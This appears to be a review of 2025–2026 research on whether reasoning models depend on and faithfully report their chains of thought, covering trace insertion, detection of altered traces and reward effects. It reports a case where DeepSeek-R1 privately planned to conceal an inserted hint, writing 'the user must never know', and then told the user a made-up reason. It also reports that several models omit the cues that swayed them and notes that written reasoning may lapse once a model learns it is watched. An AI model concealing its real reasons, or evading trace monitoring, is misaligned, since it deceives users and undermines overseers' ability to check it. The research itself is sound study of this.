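The result can also depend on how the experimenter asks for the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) describes traces whose conclusions no longer fit the evidence. A model that continued from such a trace repeated the outdated conclusion, but it answered from the evidence when given the same trace as input in a separate request. Letting the model reason again resolved most conflicts, while telling it to verify the trace did not.

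### Why a correct answer can fail

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) combined several of these links into one test. The benchmark has 7,186 items in seven tasks: programming, mathematics, logic, reading tables, understanding a passage, legal decisions and judging whether a scientific paper should be accepted. For each item, OpenAI's o3 wrote reasoning with a subtle flaw that led to a wrong answer. Han and colleagues put this text at the start of the thinking of 12 open-weight models, including Qwen3, distilled R1 and gpt-oss models, and let each model continue.

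They then had o3 identify the "stance" of each part of the output, meaning the answer that part supports. An output o has stance consistency, written χ(o) = 1, if every part keeps the stance of the text before it or explicitly identifies a reason for changing it. Let r and a be the thinking and final answer in the unaltered run, and r′ and a′ the new thinking and answer after the insertion. With S for stance, causal influence is

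κ = 1 if S(r′) ≠ S(r) or S(a′) ≠ S(a), and 0 otherwise.

The model passes on an item only if the unaltered output o and the altered output o′ are both consistent and the insertion had an influence:

RF = 1 if χ(o) = χ(o′) = κ = 1, and 0 otherwise.

Han and colleagues left out items where the model's original stance already matched the flawed reasoning, because no change would be expected there.

Suppose the model normally answers 73 in a consistent way, and the inserted reasoning leads to 63. The formula gives these results.

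| What the model does | New thinking | Response | Consistent? | Influence? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds on the error | 63 | 63 | yes | yes | yes |
| Switches to 73 without comment | 73 | 73 | no | no | no |
| Identifies the error while thinking | 73 | 73 | yes | no | no |
| Corrects it silently in the response | 63 | 73 | no | yes | no |
| Identifies the error in the response | 63 | 73 | yes | yes | yes |

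A model can therefore answer correctly and still fail because it never explains why it abandoned the inserted reasoning. Han and colleagues call this a silent correction. As the formula is written, a model also fails if it finds the error at once, explains it and returns to its original answer, because neither stance differs from the unaltered run. Yet that model has read its trace more carefully than one that passes by building on the error.

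Overall, 49.7% of outputs failed. Qwen3-32B passed most often (73%), while gpt-oss-120b passed 27% of the time and Magistral-Small 26%. Most failures were inconsistencies after the insertion. The gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small often departed from the inserted text as soon as they started writing. The Qwen and distilled R1 models more often changed stance between the thinking and the response.

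Pass rates were lowest in programming (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest in legal decisions (70%). Han and colleagues think that models have to correct errors in tasks with one right solution, and often do so without mentioning them, while legal arguments can reach different conclusions. This fits von Recum and colleagues' finding that most models recover from errors in problems they can solve. It also means that a low pass rate is partly a sign of good recovery. After Han and colleagues adjusted for model and task, accuracy and pass rate had no clear relationship.

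In two model families, versions trained on examples passed the test about 60% of the time, and adding reinforcement learning reduced this to 46% and 51%. Han and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers without rewarding coherent traces. But the models may also have become better at rejecting false reasoning, which the test often counts as a failure.

### Replacing the whole trace in an image generator

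Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, replaced the entire trace of BAGEL, a model that writes a plan before it draws a picture. The prompts described an object without naming it, and another model graded the pictures from 0 to 2. The pictures averaged 0.88 with no plan and 0.83 with filler of the same length as BAGEL's own plan. With one relevant sentence from a separate language model, they averaged 1.24, almost the same as the 1.27 with BAGEL's own plan.

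The useful part of the plan was apparently the description of what to draw. Writing down just the object's name raised the score by 0.33 when BAGEL identified the object correctly, and by 0.05 when it got the name wrong.

These results don't carry over to the language models in the other experiments, where the same process produces the reasoning and the answer, and the answer can draw on every intermediate result. An image generator has to pass its plan through a separate channel to a renderer trained on captions, which may only be able to use a short description. The external sentence could also contain the result of another model's reasoning, so its success doesn't show that reasoning was unnecessary.

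### Does the model disclose what changed its answer?

A model may change its answer because of an inserted thought but explain the answer in some other way. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* with 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each request, there was an item that the models nearly always included, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers inserted a hint into the thinking to leave that item out. An "extreme" hint gave hatred of humans as the reason, while a "plausible" one gave a milder reason, such as pseudoscientific groups' use of Einstein's name.

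The researchers sampled 100 answers per request from each of three models in each condition, for a total of 45,000. After the answers with hints, they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the missing item. They counted a reply as disclosure only if it presented the inserted reason as part of the model's own decision.

| Model | Item included, no hint | Included, extreme hint | Included, plausible hint | Disclosed, extreme hint | Disclosed, plausible hint |
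|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The hints clearly influenced the answers, but they were more like instructions than steps in an argument. Each contained the decision ("I must avoid Einstein"), and the lists had no correct answer the model could check. The large effect therefore doesn't show that a false calculation would influence the answer as much.

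The disclosure rates for plausible hints may be too low. According to the method, only answers that omitted the item were meant to get the follow-up question, but the reported 30,000 follow-ups equal the total number of answers with hints. For DeepSeek-R1, 43.6% of the answers with plausible hints still included the item, so the model had no omission to explain. If none of those counted as disclosure, the rate among answers that omitted the item would be about 63% instead of 35%. The same correction raises R1's rate for extreme hints only from 5% to 7%, so R1 would still rarely disclose those hints.

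A model can report a hint only if it can still read it, so if the software had removed the first trace before the follow-up question, a made-up reason would have been the model's best guess. But the trace was still available in at least some cases. In one, the model described the inserted text in its reply. In another, DeepSeek-R1's new thinking referred to the resentment in the hint, planned a different explanation and added that "the user must never know". It then told the user that the list had focused on work from later in the century.

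This is strong evidence of concealment in that conversation. However, the system prompt in the published examples described the thinking as private and hidden from the user, which may have encouraged secrecy. Safety training may also lead models to avoid repeating hateful text, which could explain why Qwen3-235B disclosed plausible hints four times as often as extreme ones.

Hao and colleagues also examined Qwen3-8B's activations while it gave its explanations. The activations correlated most strongly with a direction associated with flattering or pleasing the user. The highest correlation for any item was 0.56, compared with 0.41 for dishonesty. These figures would be more informative alongside the same measurements for truthful explanations.

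The position of the hint also mattered in a case study with DeepSeek-R1. The model attributed the omission to the user when the hint was in the user's message, but gave a made-up reason when the same hint was in its thinking.

### Can a model recognise text it didn't write?

It may be unfair to expect a model to describe an inserted hint as its own reason, because the hint wasn't the model's own. The reply "my thinking contains an instruction I don't recognise" would be more accurate, but it might not count as disclosure under the strict definition Hao and colleagues use.

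A model has no separate memory of writing its trace, so it could detect a change only if a passage is unlike what it would have written or doesn't fit the question. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this on four large open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.2. They altered half of the traces and warned the models that someone might have changed them. The models' accuracy was usually only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and often no better than chance, even when the second half of the trace had been deleted. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance. They were also no better at detecting changes to their own traces than to other models' traces.

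Napa and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest and asked models where the change was. The models located it in 43% to 90% of MMLU-Pro traces, but they located a single deleted or paraphrased step less than 10% of the time. In a separate detection test, accuracy fell below chance when the inserted sentence was related to the problem but didn't follow from the reasoning.

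Some closed models are better at detecting inserted thinking. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models for simple preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and inserted thinking that favoured the option each model normally rejected. For closed models, they had to put this thinking in a marked block within the visible response. When asked whether any of its earlier text had been inserted, Claude Opus 4.5 detected about 35% of the altered cases and raised no false alarms. With stronger prompting, it detected 95%.

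Claude Opus 4.5 also returned to its usual preference in 49% of these cases, often without identifying the text as foreign. Across the models, detecting an insertion and resisting it were almost unrelated (correlation 0.08). A mismatch in style mainly affected detection, while a mismatch with the model's preference mainly affected resistance.

Recognising that text is foreign is also different from finding a mistake in it. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini inserted errors into reasoning and asked 11 closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic whether it contained a mistake. The models found one in only 4.1% of cases with a hint and 1.5% without. Apparent detection rose above 95% when the reasoning followed a fixed "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3" template, but Saffarini attributes this to the template reducing the task to matching text.

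## Do long-thinking models depend on their traces more than other models do?

Training a model to think at length might make its answers depend more on what it writes before answering. To find out, researchers have to run the same test on reasoning models and on ordinary ones.

A fair comparison between a long-thinking model and another model uses the same questions and the same intervention for both. The models should differ mainly in their reasoning training, so ideally they start from the same pretrained network. They should also be about equally accurate without thinking. Suppose two models both get 86% of questions right after thinking, but without thinking one gets 19% and the other 87%. Thinking must have changed the first model's answers on at least 67% of the questions, but it may have changed the second's on only 1%. Reasoning training could explain this difference, but so could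 anything else that makes the first model bad at answering immediately.

The intervention also needs a control. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that disrupting the format of the reasoning is enough to change a model's behavior, so the raw share of changed answers overstates how much the model depends on the content. Measured against neutral filler, the base model's dependence on its reasoning was modest but statistically reliable. Without such a control, a test may only identify the models most easily disrupted by unusual input.

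### Answers before and after thinking

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of open-weight model: three instruction-tuned models, three distilled R1 models, and two trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. They asked each model for an answer before any reasoning and again afterwards. Most of the nine multiple-choice question sets covered commonsense, stories and law-school admission tests, where earlier work had found that written reasoning helps little.

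The distilled models changed their answer in 65% of cases on average, the instruction-tuned models in 25% and the reinforcement-learning models in 24%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that distilled models rely heavily on their reasoning and the others mostly don't.

Their accuracy figures suggest a different interpretation. The table shows accuracy before and after reasoning for the four models with 32 billion parameters. All but Qwen3-32B are built on Qwen2.5-32B.

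| Model | Commonsense | Reading | Science (GPQA) | Logic games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 87% → 86% | 87% → 82% | 36% → 47% | 34% → 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85% → 84% | 86% → 89% | 42% → 63% | 32% → 89% |
| QwQ-32B | 84% → 87% | 85% → 90% | 40% → 64% | 40% → 93% |
| R1 distilled, 32B | 19% → 86% | 86% → 86% | 38% → 61% | 37% → 80% |

The distilled model's 19% on commonsense questions is about what guessing among five options would give, and the two smaller distilled models scored 20%. The model almost certainly has the knowledge, since the instruction-tuned model built on the same network gets 87%. It probably couldn't respond properly when asked for an immediate answer, because its training on long traces never included such requests. Much of the 65% may therefore reflect this failure. Replacing the missing reasoning with a filler trace would have been a useful check.

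The distilled model's apparently greater dependence disappears in the other three columns, where the four models start at similar levels and the comparison is much fairer. On the reading questions they all start at 85% to 87%, and reasoning changes little. On the logic games they start at 32% to 40%, and reasoning adds 2 points for the instruction-tuned model and 43 to 57 for the other three. The distilled model gains less than the two reinforcement-learning models on the logic games, and about as much as they do on science.

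Both kinds of model changed about a quarter of their answers (25% and 24%), but reasoning raised the accuracy of the reinforcement-learning models by about 14 points, averaged over the nine sets, and that of the instruction-tuned models by less than 1.

### Confidence curves

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning did nothing, so Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked

cᵢ = P(final answer | question, first i steps of reasoning),

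with the probabilities shared among the answer options. If the model had settled before it began to write, the curve should be flat.

The instruction-tuned models' confidence in their final answer mostly stayed flat during the reasoning, except on hard questions such as those in GPQA. Qwen3-32B's confidence was often flat too. QwQ-32B's changed more, even when its answer stayed the same. The distilled models' confidence rose clearly, often with a sharp jump at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this jump as a sign that the model needed all of its reasoning. But the last step usually states the conclusion, and a model asked for its answer straight afterwards can copy it. Keeping only the last step would show whether the earlier ones mattered.

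### Why dependence and honesty came apart

The same study also tested whether models' reasoning cites what influenced their answers. It added a cue to the question, either a remark that a Stanford professor favors some option or a hidden-looking tag that marks it as correct. When a model switched to that option, the study checked whether its reasoning gave the cue as a reason. After a correction for random switches, the reasoning did so in 0% to 11% of cases for the instruction-tuned models and 33% to 72% for Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. The distilled models' reasoning cited the professor in 33% to 51% of cases, but that of the two smaller ones cited the tag in at most 7%.

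If a cue settles the answer at once, confidence in that answer should be high from the start. It was in the reinforcement-learning models, so their traces did little to change the answer, including when the trace openly acknowledged the cue's influence. In the smaller distilled models, confidence in the suggested answer rose during the trace, even when the trace never mentioned the cue. Those traces helped lead the models to the answer but left out an important reason for it.

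A well-known result in favor of reasoning models measures how often they acknowledge an influence, not whether their answers depend on the trace. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to MMLU questions. When the cue was a professor's opinion and it switched the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same pretrained network. The two models are well matched and the gap is large, but the experiment did not edit the reasoning, and the 59% covers only answers that the cue had already switched. A model would get a perfect score if it chose the professor's answer before it began reasoning and then acknowledged the influence in its trace.

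The result also varies with the cue. R1's rate was 34% when the prompt contained a long argument for one option, 25% when a black square marked the suggested option, and near zero when a user objected and asked "Are you sure?".

Chua and Evans suggest that ordinary models acknowledge cues less because developers train them with reward models, which score the whole output, including the reasoning. If a reward model has no information that the cue changed the answer, it may score a tidy argument above an admission that it did. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as the scorer, it favored responses that left the cue out. This evidence is indirect because they had no access to developers' actual reward models.

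### What rewarding only the answer does

Measuring one model before and after reasoning training largely avoids the problem of finding matched models. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of task, one at a time, and rewarded only the answer. The tasks included geometry, small sudokus and rotating grids of numbers. The model could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, far fewer than most reasoning models use.

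Their measure of causal importance builds on truncation. Let pₖ be the probability of the model's answer when it has only the first k tokens of its reasoning, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Then

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Here each distribution has just two outcomes, giving that answer or not, so

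JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2,

where H(p) = −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p). The divergence is zero when p and q are equal. Suppose the probability of the answer is 0.2 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 from then on. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is about 0.40 in the first half and 0 in the second, so CIR is about 0.20.

If the jump came after a tenth of the reasoning instead, CIR would be only 0.04, even though the model would need that tenth just as much. A low score can therefore mean that the model settled on its answer early in the text rather than before writing any of it.

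The other measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The reasoning passes if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times. In the baker's problem, "14 × 12 = 168, then subtract 95" would probably pass. "Multiply the trays by the rolls, then subtract the sales" would fail, because the numbers appear only in the question.

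Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks during training, and sufficiency fell on 17. After training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. In some cases the model wrote almost no reasoning. On futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, another trained model, Llama-3.2-3B, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

A control run shows why. Yu and colleagues trained the same model on the same tasks to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the direct version was about 5 points more accurate than the reasoning version. On tasks where at least one measure was high, the reasoning version was 18 points more accurate. Outcome rewards apparently don't make a model use its reasoning on tasks it can learn to solve without it.

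The opposite happened on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Among the 40 tasks, causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

Yu and colleagues also tried imitation before reinforcement learning. They took eight tasks with scores near zero and first trained the model on worked reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini, without the answers. With 64 examples per task, causal importance ended near 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without imitation. Accuracy also rose when there were enough examples, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. The original model may have been unable to produce useful reasoning for these tasks, so reinforcement learning had none to reward.

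### Does reinforcement learning strengthen the link?

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Correlation or Causation*. They replaced a model's worked solution with random reasoning, and in a separate test added a wrong suggestion to the question. They call a model's result on a task ideal if the random reasoning significantly lowers accuracy and the suggestion doesn't. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the distilled R1 model built on the same network each had ideal results on three of six tasks, and QwQ-32B had them on five. After they trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, its number of ideal results rose from one to four.

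But the trained model did not depend more on its reasoning. Random reasoning removed 61.2% of the original accuracy on average before training and 58.7% after. The count rose mainly because wrong suggestions stopped having a significant effect on three more tasks. Resisting suggestions is different from depending on the written reasoning, so the two studies disagree less than their titles imply.

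Fu and colleagues also changed DeepSeek-R1's thinking trace and the worked solution in its response separately. On three-digit multiplication, random text in the trace lowered accuracy only from 99.0% to 98.8%, while random text in the worked solution lowered it to 65.2%. This doesn't show that R1 had ignored its thinking, because the first test kept the original solution, and the thinking may have determined what that solution contained.

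*Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) disagrees with Lewis-Lim and colleagues about distilled models. It planted wrong answers in models' memories and found that reasoning had more influence in models trained by reinforcement learning, while distilled models relied more on retrieved answers. Sometimes the written reasoning justified the planted answer. Both findings could be right, because a distilled model may need to write before it can answer properly and still use that writing to justify an answer it remembered.

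### A very large gap with doubtful causes

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the most striking evidence that reasoning training makes models depend more on their traces. Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models on up to six tasks, including judging whether film reviews are positive, and removed one sentence of reasoning at a time. For OpenAI's o4-mini, removing a sentence changed the answer in 74% to 88% of cases on five of the tasks, and in 24% on medical questions. The share was under 18% for most of the models they class as general-purpose. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning for reasoning.

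Basu and Chakraborty asked each model to reason step by step, split the response into sentences, and sent the question back in a new request with some of the sentences removed. For o4-mini, these sentences came from the visible response, not the hidden thinking trace, and the model could think privately again in the new request. The test therefore shows how o4-mini handles a partial solution in its prompt, and provides almost no evidence about how much it depends on its hidden trace.

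The o4-mini figures are also hard to believe. In a companion test on film reviews, the model received the review and a single sentence of its reasoning. It returned to its original verdict only 1.6% of the time, though random guessing between the two possible verdicts would match half the time. When the sentences were only reordered, the study's software recorded a changed verdict in 91% of cases. The software counted a missing verdict as a changed one, and many replies may have lacked a readable verdict because o4-mini's private thinking counts toward the limit on output tokens and could have used it up. Claude Opus's rate on one task had already fallen from 73% to 3.5% after Basu and Chakraborty corrected how the software read the answers.

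Their division of models by training is also flawed. The two DeepSeek models in the reinforcement-learning group are distilled models, which learned by imitation, and the general-purpose group includes gpt-oss-120b, which is a reasoning model. Grok-4's developer hadn't disclosed its training, so they used its behavior in the tests to class its reasoning mode as lacking reinforcement learning. The grouping therefore depends partly on the test results and can't be used to explain them.

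A low rate is ambiguous too, because written reasoning often repeats itself. In the baker's trace, removing "168 minus 95 is 73" leaves "So 73 rolls are left". If two lines of reasoning are each enough for the answer, removing a sentence from one leaves the other intact, and the rate can be zero. So GPT-5.4's rate of 0.1% on film reviews would not require the 1,000 or more independent lines of reasoning that Basu and Chakraborty claim in their reply.

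Their comparisons within a single ordinary model are more informative. They wrote short reviews that contained either one clear signal or conflicting ones, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. Removing a sentence changed Claude Opus's verdict in 3% of cases with one signal and 35% of cases with conflicting signals. DeepSeek-V3.2's verdict changed in 8% and 28% of cases, respectively. How much a model depends on its trace can evidently vary a great deal with the task, even when the training is the same.

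### Replacing activations instead of text

In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with ones from a run without reasoning, and compared the damage with that from doing the same at random other tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more dependence on the reasoning tokens, Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082 and the larger, ordinary phi-4 scored 0.0065. But Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which can also think at length, scored almost zero, and a model without special reasoning training had the highest score (0.123). These averages come from only 20 questions, and the reasoning text came from the dataset rather than the models, so they don't support a general ranking.

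### Needing to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between tasks that a model would fail without reasoning in writing and tasks where it merely tends to reason that way. Most of these comparisons mix the two. R1 can be swayed by the professor's opinion without writing it down, so its 59% reflects a tendency to write it down.

Yu and colleagues have the clearest evidence that a model can depend on reasoning it doesn't need. In a further experiment, they added the causal importance of the reasoning to the reward. The model's answers came to depend more on its reasoning, but its accuracy was about the same as with the ordinary reward.

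The difference between a tendency to reason in writing and a need to do so matters for anyone who reads traces to monitor a model. Korbak and colleagues warn that the tendency may disappear if, for example, training penalizes long reasoning or the model learns that someone is watching. The need lasts as long as the model can't do the task another way. Newer models can solve harder problems without written reasoning, so fewer tasks now require it.

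### Training, difficulty or unaided ability?

Reasoning training can't fully explain how much a model depends on its reasoning, because ordinary models sometimes depend heavily on theirs. When Fu and colleagues gave GPT-4 random reasoning, its accuracy fell from 81.6% to 4.0% on three-digit multiplication, but only from 99.8% to 99.4% on nine-digit addition. The same reinforcement learning also increased the causal importance of the reasoning in some tasks and reduced it in others.

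Difficulty seems to explain much of this. Jia and Mu found that inserted errors do more damage on harder tasks, and Boppana and colleagues found that R1's answer becomes available later on harder questions. The relevant difficulty is how hard the task is for the particular model without written reasoning. GPT-4, for example, apparently didn't need correct working for nine-digit addition, though the task looks laborious to a person. The direct-answer control that Yu and colleagues used is valuable because it separates this unaided ability from difficulty in general. However, it shows what the model can learn to do without writing, not what the version trained to reason could do if its reasoning were removed.

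Training still affects how much models gain from written reasoning when they score about the same without it. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B share a pretrained network, but on the logic games, written reasoning raises the first from 34% to 36% and the second from 40% to 93%. The most likely explanation is that reasoning training makes the text much more useful on problems the model can't solve at once. Neither model gained much on the reading questions, which both could already answer well.

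This comparison has weaknesses. A gain in accuracy shows only the minimum number of answers that changed, because an instruction-tuned model can also swap one wrong answer for another. QwQ-32B's starting accuracy may have been artificially low because the demand for an immediate answer was unfamiliar. Distilled and reinforcement-learning models also shouldn't form a single group, because *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found that the two kinds of training teach fundamentally different things. *Why2Speak* found that results of reinforcement learning varied substantially between runs, so one trained model can't represent the method.

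A stronger test would compare an ordinary model with a reasoning-trained one built on the same network, on problems that both solve with written reasoning but fail without it. The experimenter would replace part of each model's reasoning with filler of the same length, limit the response so that neither model could restart its reasoning, and repeat the test over several training runs. None of these studies did all of this. Filler is better here than inserted errors, which a reasoning-trained model might find and correct.
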